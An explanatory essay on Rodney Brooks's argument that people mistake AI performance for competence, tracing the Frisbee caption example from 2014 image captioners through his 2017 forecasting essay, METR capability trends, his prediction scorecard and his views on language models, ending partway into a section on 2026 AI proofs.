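# Rodney Brooks on mistaking performance for competence: the Frisbee caption example

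## Image captioners and the Frisbee argument, 2014 to 2017

In a September 2017 essay on why so many predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) go wrong, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the Frisbee caption example to illustrate a common mistake in judging AI. Some programs of the time could label a photograph with a phrase such as "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who says that about a photograph also knows what shape a Frisbee is, that nobody eats one and that a small baby cannot play. The programs had none of this knowledge. Brooks worried that people who heard about the label would credit the program with this knowledge, and would then expect far too much of AI far too soon.

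Brooks was born in Adelaide and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. He spent ten years running its AI laboratory and then the larger laboratory that replaced it. He also co-founded the robot companies iRobot, known for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics. In a public lecture on AI at Oxford, Brooks (2018) described himself as someone trying to inject realism into the discussion.

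Brooks called the mistake a confusion of performance with competence. Performance, in his sense, is how well a person or machine does on one observed task. Competence is the wider set of related things that the person or machine can do and understand. Noam Chomsky gave the two words different meanings in linguistics in the 1960s. He used competence for a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance for the speaker's use of it on a given occasion, including slips and hesitations. A speaker's performance in that sense usually falls short of their competence, whereas the machines Brooks describes perform a task well with very little competence.

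### How a 2014 captioner worked

An image captioner is a program that takes a picture and outputs one sentence describing it, and does nothing else. Several research groups built one in 2014. Newspapers covered Google's, and *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes its design.

Google's image captioner joins two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The first network, which processes the picture, had already learned from a large collection of labelled photographs to sort pictures by the objects in them. Its last layer gave a probability for each kind of object. The Google team removed that layer and used the output of the one before it, a list of numbers that summarises the picture.

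The second network produces the words. It receives the picture's numbers only once, before the first word, and then computes a probability for every word in its dictionary. One word goes into the caption and becomes the network's next input, and the network computes new probabilities for the following word. This continues until the network outputs a stop signal. In practice, the program kept the twenty most probable part-sentences at each step, so that an unpromising first word could still lead to a good caption.

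Both halves depend on human work. The main training collection, Microsoft's COCO, had about 83,000 training photographs, each with five sentences that people had written about it. Training adjusted the weights, chiefly those of the second network, so that the human sentences became more probable. With I for the image and S for a sentence made up of the words S₁, S₂ and so on (S₀ is just a start signal), training pushed up this sum over all the pairs of pictures and captions:

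log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the log-probability of the next word, given the picture and the words before it in the caption. The captioner took no other input, so nobody could ask it a question. A programmer could have fed the words of a question into the second network in place of the caption's opening words, but the network would only have continued with words that tend to come next in captions, because captions were the only sentences it was trained on.

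Letting the system accept questions would not have helped much either. The annotators had described what they could see in each photograph. People do not write under a picture of a Frisbee game that the disc is inedible or that the players are all older than three months. Anything the system learned about Frisbees came from which words appeared with which patterns of pixels.

Much of the output was also close to copying. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of the time, their system's top-ranked caption appeared word for word in the training set, where an annotator had written it for another photograph. They were not surprised, given how small the training set was, and they pointed out that about half of the fifteen best candidates for a picture were new sentences.

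The system's headline scores overstated its ability even at captioning alone. It scored 27.7 on COCO under BLEU-4, an automatic measure that counts how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same picture. Human captions scored 21.7 against one another. But when the team asked people to rate captions from 1 to 4 on a smaller collection of photographs, the machine's captions averaged 2.37 and the human ones 3.89.

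The system did learn a little about how things in the world are related, at least as captions reflect it, though it could use this only to write more captions. Its second network stores each word as a list of numbers, and after training, words with related meanings had ended up near each other. The nearest neighbours of "horse" were pony, donkey, pig, goat and mule.

The Frisbee sentence was one of the examples that made the system famous. Gizmodo's *Computers Wrote the Caption for This Photograph, and Changed Everything* printed the machine's caption, "A group of young people playing a game of frisbee", beside a human's, "A group of men playing frisbee in the park." The machine's is arguably as good. The failures in the same batch are more telling. The system described a dog that was obviously standing still as jumping to catch a Frisbee. One candidate caption from another system, built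 at the University of Toronto, was "a group of people playing on a frisbee". A person might misjudge what a dog is doing, but would be unlikely to describe a group of people as being on top of a Frisbee.

Brooks very probably took the example in his 2017 essay from Google's caption. The essay mentions only image labelling systems in general, and the wording differs, since the park is in the human's caption and not in the machine's. But in his Oxford lecture a year later, Brooks showed Google's picture, quoted its caption, traced its fame to a 2014 *New York Times* article by John Markoff, and asked his Frisbee questions about that image. He also admitted that the caption had impressed him, and said that most AI researchers were surprised a program could do this at all.

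### Chess programs and the baby with a toy

Brooks was working towards the argument before he used the Frisbee example. *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which the website Robohub carried in November 2014, answered public figures who feared malevolent AI. Brooks wrote that machines could now tell whether a picture showed a cat, but that this did little to help them know what "catness" is, or that cats and dogs are more like each other than either is like a salamander. He also wrote that his own company's Roomba can find its way round a rearranged room and go back over a dirty patch, but has no notion that houses or people exist. The salamander remark was a little too strong. Google's captioning system, published the same month, placed the word "horse" close to words for similar animals, though this was a similarity between words in captions and fell far short of knowing what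 a horse is.

Brooks added the words performance and competence to the argument a few months later, when the website Edge asked a large group of thinkers its annual question for 2015, what they thought about machines that think. His answer, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), was the earliest version of the argument in the form it later took, and it used two examples.

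One was chess. A supercomputer had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. These programs search a huge tree of possible moves and replies and score the resulting positions. The only available explanation for why one move is better than another is that it leads to a part of the tree where the opponent has worse options. A strong human player can explain why a certain type of move tends to be good, and can teach that to somebody else. People can practice against the program, but they have to work out all the lessons themselves. Brooks thought that making such programs stronger brought nobody closer to competence in chess.

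The chess case is useful because the machine's performance is beyond dispute. It already played better than everyone, so no one could reply that it merely needed to improve.

The other example was a picture that a captioner had labelled as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks wrote that a person would see the same thing, and that the label was much better than experts five years earlier would have expected. But a person also sees where the baby is and how its body fits together. The program had only a probability that each pixel belonged to a baby, and it could not rule out that pixels at opposite edges of the picture belonged to the same baby. One part of the network might respond to eye-like patches and another to foot-like patches, but nothing constrained where eyes and feet could be relative to each other. The program could therefore label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby", though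 a person would see at once that it was a collage. It also could not identify where a robot should reach to pick the baby up or where it should hold a bottle.

Brooks did not report testing such a collage; he inferred from the system's design what would fool it. In his 2018 Oxford lecture he gave firmer evidence, describing work in which a program altered images step by step until a network classified them as a guitar or a penguin with close to 100% confidence, though they showed neither. His favourite was an image classified as a "school bus" that had the right yellow in it. He took these results to mean that such networks have no real understanding of how the parts of a scene fit together in space. These networks only classified images, but the first half of Google's captioner is a network of the same family.

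Brooks ends the Edge essay with the fears that prompted it. He compares expecting machines to conquer humanity because of these programs to seeing a more efficient petrol engine and concluding that warp drives must be coming soon.

### The Frisbee passage

Brooks published the fuller version of the argument on his blog on 7 September 2017. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists seven ways of thinking that lead to bad forecasts. The third is mistaking performance for competence, and the other six range from using words like "learn" loosely to being impatient about how fast new hardware spreads. *MIT Technology Review* published a version for a wider public on 6 October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

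This time Brooks (2017) began with people, writing that everyone learns to estimate from small samples what others can do. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions in our language, we then ask how to pay on the bus. If a teenager gets a game console onto the home wifi, we expect help with the new tablet. We also lower our estimates when someone does badly. If a hardware store employee sends us to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, we don't ask them where the bathroom fittings are. The estimate also depends on who the person is. We are confident that someone who drives a manual car can drive an automatic, but we might not count on a North American who drives an automatic to be able to drive a manual.

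This habit is to infer competence from performance. People see one task done well and judge what else the doer can do, using a rule they learned from dealing with other people. The habit mostly works among people who know each other's ways, but Brooks remarked that it goes badly wrong when people judge those outside their own "tribe", and he saw this as the root of racism and sexism.

Then comes the photograph. Somebody who says that it shows people playing Frisbee in the park can presumably also answer these questions:

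- What shape is a Frisbee?
- Roughly how far can a person throw one?
- Can a person eat one?
- Roughly how many people play at once?
- Can a three-month-old play?
- Is today's weather suitable for it?

The questions on the list require different kinds of knowledge. The shape of a Frisbee is visible in the picture. The throwing distance and the number of players are facts about the game that somebody could look up. Hardly anyone has needed to state that a three-month-old cannot play, because a person can work it out from what babies are like and what the game demands. Today's weather is neither in the photograph nor in general knowledge, so a person has to look out of the window and judge whether the wind is too strong. A machine could answer some of these questions and fail on others, and what a failure showed would depend on the question.

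Brooks wrote that the labelling systems of 2017 had no chance of answering any of these questions, for two reasons. The systems could only label more pictures, so there was no way to ask them anything. They also had no knowledge of what a person is, or that parks are usually outdoors, that people have ages, and that weather does more than change how a photo looks. His argument rests on this lack of knowledge, which is a larger problem than the lack of a way to ask questions, since engineers can change a program's inputs.

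Brooks still saw a use for the systems. Good labels let a search engine find pictures from words, and since the engine shows several results at once, the person searching can supply the judgement the program lacks.

Readers picked up the distinction quickly. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) explained competence as the ability to apply a demonstrated skill to related tasks. That explanation is fair but slightly narrower than what Brooks meant, since his questions test for plain knowledge as much as for transferable skill.

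### Three claims in one argument

The passage makes three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that people judge machines by a rule they learned from people. The second is that machines' competence is far narrower than that rule leads people to expect. The third is that predictions based on the rule therefore overshoot.

Brooks's claim about how people judge is psychological. It requires that people have a rule for inferring competence from performance, and that they apply this rule to machines. His examples of bus stops and hardware stores make it easy to accept that people have the rule, but to show that they apply it to machines he offered only his experience of public debate, and no experiment. People also don't apply it to every machine. Nobody who watches a pocket calculator multiply two long numbers supposes that it could teach arithmetic.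 An English sentence about a photograph may trigger the habit when a row of digits does not, because until recently only people produced such sentences, but that guess would need to be tested.

A reader of the blog raised a different objection to the rule, commenting that humans, too, can label things they do not understand. Toddlers learn to say "Frisbee" and "park" long before they know about distances, ages or weather. A toddler may correctly call one thing purple and another blue and still give a blank stare when asked what colour something is. Brooks answered that he had meant what we reasonably assume about adults. The reply is consistent with his text, which already makes an exception for a person from another culture who cannot tell what is going on in the picture. But it concedes that a caption alone is not good evidence of wider knowledge. A caption is good evidence when it comes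 from an adult who grew up around parks and Frisbees, because we already know a great deal about such adults. We lack that background for a new kind of machine, and observers wrongly fill it in from what they know about people. On this reading, the toddler example supports Brooks's argument more than it weakens it.

The claim that machine competence is narrow is about engineering and has to be checked for each machine. It holds for a system only if the system has some of the abilities that go together in people but lacks others. This is almost certainly true of the 2014 captioners, because their design gave them no way to answer questions. The case is nearly as clear for chess programs. Brooks made a broader claim about "today's robots and AI systems", describing the technology as it stood in 2017. He gave no reason why a machine could never have the wider competence, and elsewhere in the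 essay he says he believes general AI is possible in principle. If someone built a system with a much wider range of abilities, this part of the argument would need to be checked again.

This mistake makes predictions overshoot only if forecasters rely on the rule, rather than on, say, trends in computing power or surveys of experts, and if the missing competence is slow to arrive. A forecaster who wrongly believes that a captioner understands Frisbees will expect too much of it this year. But if other researchers need only a few years to build a machine that does understand them, a forecast for the following decade may still turn out right, though for bad reasons. Brooks thought the competence would take a long time to arrive. He said this error distorts predictions about human-level general AI, machines that improve themselves without limit, and very capable machines with the wrong goals.

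Brooks did not trace any particular forecast back to the mistake in the Frisbee passage. The one forecast he disputes with numbers, at the start of the essay, was that the United States would go from about a million grounds and maintenance workers to 50,000 within ten to twenty years. He objected that no robots were doing those jobs and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could. The forecast therefore cannot have come from reading too much into a robot's performance, since there had been no such performance.

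## The six other errors in the essay, and how they have fared

Mistaking performance for competence is one of the seven errors in the 2017 essay, and Brooks wrote that a pundit's argument usually contains two, three or four of them. Two of the other six, imagining magic and trusting what Brooks called suitcase words, lead people towards the Frisbee error. The remaining four are about how fast technology improves and spreads, and what else changes in the meantime, so a forecaster who knew exactly what an image captioner could do might still make any of them.

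### The short run and the long run

Brooks's list opens with the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Brooks's example was GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 to help its forces bomb targets precisely. They first used the system in combat in 1991, distrusted it through the nineties and nearly cancelled it several times. By 2017 it was helping to synchronise the American electrical grid, and Brooks's watch used it to record which side of the street he was running on.

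Brooks thought people had overestimated AI's short-run effects in the 1960s, 1980s and 2010s, and were probably underestimating its long-run effects. The saying is hard to test because it doesn't specify when the short run ends. A reader commented under the essay that exponential growth also starts slowly and then exceeds all expectations, so this item seemed to support the exponential thinking that Brooks attacks later in the list. Recent experience with AI goes against the short-run half of the saying. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, found that most had been too low.

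### Magic and suitcase words

"Imagining magic" comes from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play church music and do arithmetic quickly, but would have no idea how. He might not guess that it needs recharging, and he might well ask whether it could turn lead into gold. Someone who can't see how a device works can't tell what its limits are. With a captioner, the easiest guess is that its limits match those of a person who does the same task, and that guess leads to the Frisbee error.

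Brooks complained that people in debates told him he did not understand how powerful future AI would be. He thought this was not an argument, because nobody could refute it. But not knowing how a future machine will work is also a poor basis for saying what it won't do. Brooks partly admitted this when he quoted another of Clarke's laws, that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and said he should probably be wary of it himself.

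The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the term "suitcase words" for words that carry many meanings. Brooks's main example was "learning". Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and neither resembles machine learning in 2017, which required engineers to prepare special data and a special structure for each new problem. People who read that a machine had learned something pictured a person learning it. Brooks listed more than twenty such verbs, among them "describe", "understand" and "reason". This error is closely related to the Frisbee error, because readers told that a program "describes" photographs are likely to imagine that it knows what is in them.

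Part of Brooks's account of machine learning is now out of date. One general-purpose model can take tests in mathematics, science and chess without a structure built for each. His warning about the word "learning" still has some force, though. People normally retain what they learn from one day to the next, but *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) points out that large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, would need some added form of memory to carry long-term context.

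### Exponentials

Brooks's example of a failed exponential was a graph he had once used to impress sponsors. It showed the storage of an iPod costing about $400 doubling every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest one on sale that year held 128. Once the device could hold any reasonable person's music library, customers stopped demanding more.

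Growth that looks exponential can also stop at a physical limit, or it may never have been exponential, which is how Brooks saw progress in AI. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted fifty years because a chip stores a yes or a no as the presence or absence of charge, which still works when the charge is halved. Brooks saw no similar process behind progress in AI. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had taken thirty years to succeed, and nobody had predicted when it would. He called it "an isolated event" and thought others might follow, but he saw no law that could predict how often.

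The best-known evidence against this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In the standard version of the calculation, the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t is

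P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In March 2025 the best models could finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and METR estimated that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Brooks had written in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Whether models now "understand" code depends partly on what is meant by that suitcase word, but the best public models finish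 about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a little over three working days.

Several people have tested how reliable the curve is. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This undermines a simple reading of the earlier growth more than of the recent growth, because the leading models passed thirty minutes some time ago. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong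 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. So the curve probably exaggerates what a company can hand over to a model today, but it is still good evidence that progress on a large class of tasks has been fast and fairly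 regular.

Costs have also fallen steadily. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold two years later. These figures are prices, and a reader objected that some of the fall may be subsidy, since investors are covering AI companies' losses. The estimate also covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it doesn't show how quickly new abilities arrive.

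Brooks also said that no process was driving repeated advances. AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, which could be such a process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the gain. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

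Brooks's phrase "isolated event" was a poor guide to the next nine years. He was right that nothing guarantees the next doubling, but someone who extended the curve would have predicted well. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra extrapolated METR's trend, adjusted the result upwards and guessed a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

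### Hollywood scenarios and the speed of deployment

Brooks complained that Hollywood films add one new technology to a world that otherwise stays the same. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot nearly indistinguishable from a human. Brooks thought that people who feared a sudden superintelligence made the same mistake. He expected less capable, merely annoying machines to come first, and people to gain experience with them and adapt.

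The intermediate machines did come, and organisations such as METR now study them closely. But Brooks's argument also depends on people having enough time to learn from each generation before the next arrives, and he assumed they would have plenty. If capabilities double every few months and AI research itself is speeding up, they may have much less.

The last error concerns the speed of deployment. Brooks pointed out that the US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s, and that new factories still used a type of controller introduced in 1968. Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain such controllers on the day he wrote. He predicted that self-driving cars would take "decades, not years". A van had driven itself 20 kilometres along a German motorway in 1987, and he thought real deployment might come four, five or six decades after that, between 2027 and 2047.

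In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks gave figures for the general rule. A research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" may follow, with major improvements every six months or so, which is consistent with a curve like METR's. But even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone in his historical examples had also believed that "this time is different", but he offered no figures on how fast AI was spreading.

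Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reported in November 2026 that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

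A quarter of businesses adopted ChatGPT or something like it within about four years of its becoming widely known at the end of 2022. That is quick compared with Brooks's own example, the Linux operating system, which dates from 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He did not say what share of firms would count as full scale, so we can't tell from the adoption figures whether 20 years is right. The profit figure supports him better, because many firms have found a use for AI but most have yet to see an effect on their profits.

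### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long table of predictions with dates, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. In the January 2026 scorecard he judged that they had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, then ruled on seven more in mid-2026, some of them 18 months early. These are the main items on AI, robots and driverless cars:

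| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, by 2027 | Right: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that takes a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demonstration yet; 2028 called early as right |
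| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Called early as right; really much further off |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, product NET 2030 | No demonstration yet; product date "in real danger" |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Called early as right |

Brooks's prediction of the "next big thing" is his most impressive success. He also said in 2018 that the decisive papers would already exist, and the paper behind the design of LLMs had appeared in June 2017. But he admitted that he had been lucky with the date and had no idea that the next big thing would be LLMs.

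The rest of Brooks's record needs careful reading because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens early. A prediction about a robot therefore counts as correct even if the robot never arrives. Brooks acknowledges this, and he expected to mark some of his Mars dates "not wrong" even though he called them wildly optimistic.

Brooks also decides for himself whether a predicted technology has arrived. One of his predictions, still open, is that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, arguably offers this already. Brooks objects that remote staff step in when the cars are stuck. He gives the good example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than the staff could answer,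 and blocked junctions. But he agreed to count services with remote staff when he scored the fifty-city prediction. Under the same rule, the 2032 prediction would probably have failed already because it was too pessimistic.

In the October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion about forecasters in general. The public and superforecasters (forecasters with unusually accurate records) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

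Both records can be right because they cover different things. Most of Brooks's predictions are about machines that must work among people, in homes and streets, and about how soon companies will deploy them. Todd scored forecasts of what software can do and how much it earns, over a period when both were rising very fast. A model can go from failing a mathematics benchmark to nearly completing it without anyone building a robot hand, obtaining a permit or rewiring a factory. Brooks's 2018 table made no forecasts of test scores, so very little in it could have gone wrong in the way Todd describes.

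Revenue is harder to reconcile with Brooks's view, because it depends on customers as well as laboratories. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July. Customers were therefore buying AI much faster than expected, even though most companies in McKinsey's survey reported no effect on their operating profit.

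## Machines that can answer the Frisbee questions, and Brooks's reply

When Brooks wrote in 2017 that there was no way to ask a labelling system about Frisbees, other programs had been answering questions about photographs for two years. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced visual question answering in *VQA*. In this task, a program receives a picture and a free-form question about it, and answers in ordinary language. They published about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions, and expected the task to require a more detailed understanding of a picture than writing a generic caption does. Most of the images came from COCO, the collection that Google's captioner had learned from.

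Ten people answered each question, and a program's score depended on how many of them had given the same answer. *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) gives the rule as

score = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Matching three of the ten therefore earned full marks. About 40% of the questions wanted a yes or a no, and according to *VQABQ* (2017), which describes one of the competing systems, 90% of the answers were single words. People scored about 83% on this test, and the best system in the 2015 paper scored about 58%.

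A version of that system that never received the picture still scored about 50%. Yash Goyal and colleagues showed why in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017). "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", so a program could do well by learning which answers usually followed which opening words. For each question, Goyal's team had people find a similar picture with a different answer. Existing systems did much worse on the new pairs.

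Brooks's claim was still correct because it was about labelling systems, but he left out the programs that came closest to being a counterexample. One of them could have accepted "What shape is a Frisbee?" and might well have output "round". Its training would have given it little information about how far a person can throw one, because the training answers mostly described what was in pictures. People could also make the Frisbee error about these systems. Anyone who saw one answer "tennis" correctly would have assumed that it had found a racket or a net in the photograph, when it might have used only the question.

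### The questions put to a current model

A multimodal model is a large language model that also takes in images. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks describes the first steps in processing text. A small program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English needs roughly 50,000 different tokens. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, 12,288 for GPT-3. In a common multimodal design, another network turns patches of a picture into lists of the same length, which the model handles like tokens. The model then predicts the text that should follow the picture and the question.

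Current models differ from Google's 2014 captioner most in their training text. The captioner learned from captions, while a current model learns from a large share of everything people have put online and is then trained further to answer questions. One system can therefore caption a photograph, respond to a follow-up question and draw on information that the photograph doesn't show. The first of Brooks's two reasons, that there was no way to ask, no longer applies. The second was that the systems had no relevant knowledge, and whether that still holds has to be considered separately for each of his questions.

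The shape of a Frisbee, whether a person can eat one, how far it flies and how many people play are stable, documented facts. A model can answer questions about them from its training alone, and these questions are far easier than the PhD-level science questions that models now answer for a fraction of a cent. Trust remains a problem, because a model can give a wrong distance as fluently as a right one. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Google's Gemini now attaches links to its answers so that people can check them.

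A model has to infer the answer to the question about the three-month-old by combining what its training text contained about babies, who cannot yet sit up at that age, with what the game requires. Current models can do this, but Brooks's question is no longer a good test of it, because his list has been online since 2017 and models have almost certainly trained on it. A newly invented case, such as a player with both arms in plaster or a Frisbee made of glass, would be a better test. The best evidence that models can work out something nobody has written down now comes from mathematics.

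A model cannot learn from training whether today's weather is suitable, because its training ended before today. It needs the date, the park's location and a connection to a weather service or search engine, and must then judge whether the wind is too strong. Consumer products often supply such connections, so testing a product can give different results from testing the model alone. Brooks expects useful systems to be built in roughly this way. In the Newsweek interview *The Myth Buster*, he predicted that language models would handle the language and pass the core of the work to other modules.

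Brooks's 2015 essay also raised the test of whether a system can act on what it sees. The captioner could not identify where a robot should reach to pick up the baby, and nothing in it constrained where eyes and feet could be. The second complaint is now partly out of date. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) listed real-time detection of people and their poses among the things that robots can now do with their onboard computers. Lifting a baby is still much harder than locating its shoulders. Brooks also listed trainable image labelling, the technology behind the Frisbee example, as one reason why it was "a golden age" for putting robots to work.

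### Brooks on language models, 2023 to 2026

Brooks first replied at length in *What Will Transformers Transform?* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. People were concluding from ChatGPT's fluency that general AI had nearly arrived, and Brooks called this a clear example of mistaking performance for competence. He wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason, and it has no model of the world". In his view, it had only correlations between words and no knowledge of how they connect to anything.

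One of Brooks's examples came from the economist Gary Smith. Smith told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT answered that the table was. When Smith asked whether a smaller car would help, it said that it could. Brooks found the system so misleading because a person who could write its better jokes would not make that mistake. The example is good evidence about the ChatGPT of early 2023, but much weaker evidence that no GPT could ever reason, since a later model might get it right.

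Brooks wondered whether he was being unfair. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that people first overrate a remarkable new thing and then, when disappointed, undervalue it. Having watched many waves of AI excitement fail, he asked whether he was now "just pattern matching".

In 2024, Brooks turned the Frisbee argument into the first law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. It holds that when an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related, and the estimate is usually far too high. The other two laws are that most successful AI has a person somewhere in the loop, and that AI systems meet a long series of rare cases unless their makers restrict where they operate. He also repeated the claim about reasoning in stronger terms, writing that LLMs did not reason "by any reasonable definition" and that calling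 what they did a different kind of reasoning would lead to gross failures in predicting how well they work.

The first law, that people usually overestimate machines' competence, could be true even if the claim about reasoning were false, because people can overestimate even machines that can do a great deal.

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, from May 2025, Brooks explained why language in particular misleads people. He compared an LLM to a fast talker who convinces people that there is more to him than there is. Somebody who speaks well can usually also reason and tell true statements from false ones, so people expect the same of a fluent machine. He thought a humanoid robot misleads in a similar way, because people expect a machine shaped like a person to do whatever a person can. He wrote that LLMs can only predict likely next words, and he scorned the investors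 and academics who believed that an ability to reason must have emerged somewhere in the network.

This argument relies on how the machine works, and it is weaker here than it was for the captioner, whose design ruled out questions. Knowing that a program predicts the next word doesn't tell us what it must compute to predict well. To continue "48,317 plus 9,256 equals" correctly, it has to do the addition or something equivalent, unless that exact sum was in its training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether LLMs can do this sort of thing.

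In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer", and pointed to lawyers who had filed briefs citing precedents that a model had made up. Brooks himself had asked ChatGPT how to make freshly written machine code executable while he was moving a compiler to Apple's new M1 chips. The reply sounded knowledgeable, but his two accounts of what was wrong with it differ. In 2023 he said that it was right for older Macs and wrong for his. In 2026 he recalled that it included library functions that turned out not to exist.

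But he also reported "real progress" in coding assistants, which no longer gave programmers this sort of trouble. He called coding a narrow field, and argued that improvement now comes more from "boxing in", or surrounding a model with mechanisms that limit what it can say and do, than from further training. Coding fits that view to some extent, because compilers and tests catch many mistakes before a person has to, but the model still writes the program.

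### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical proof is a hard test of the claim that LLMs cannot reason, because each step has to follow from what came before. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, for points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

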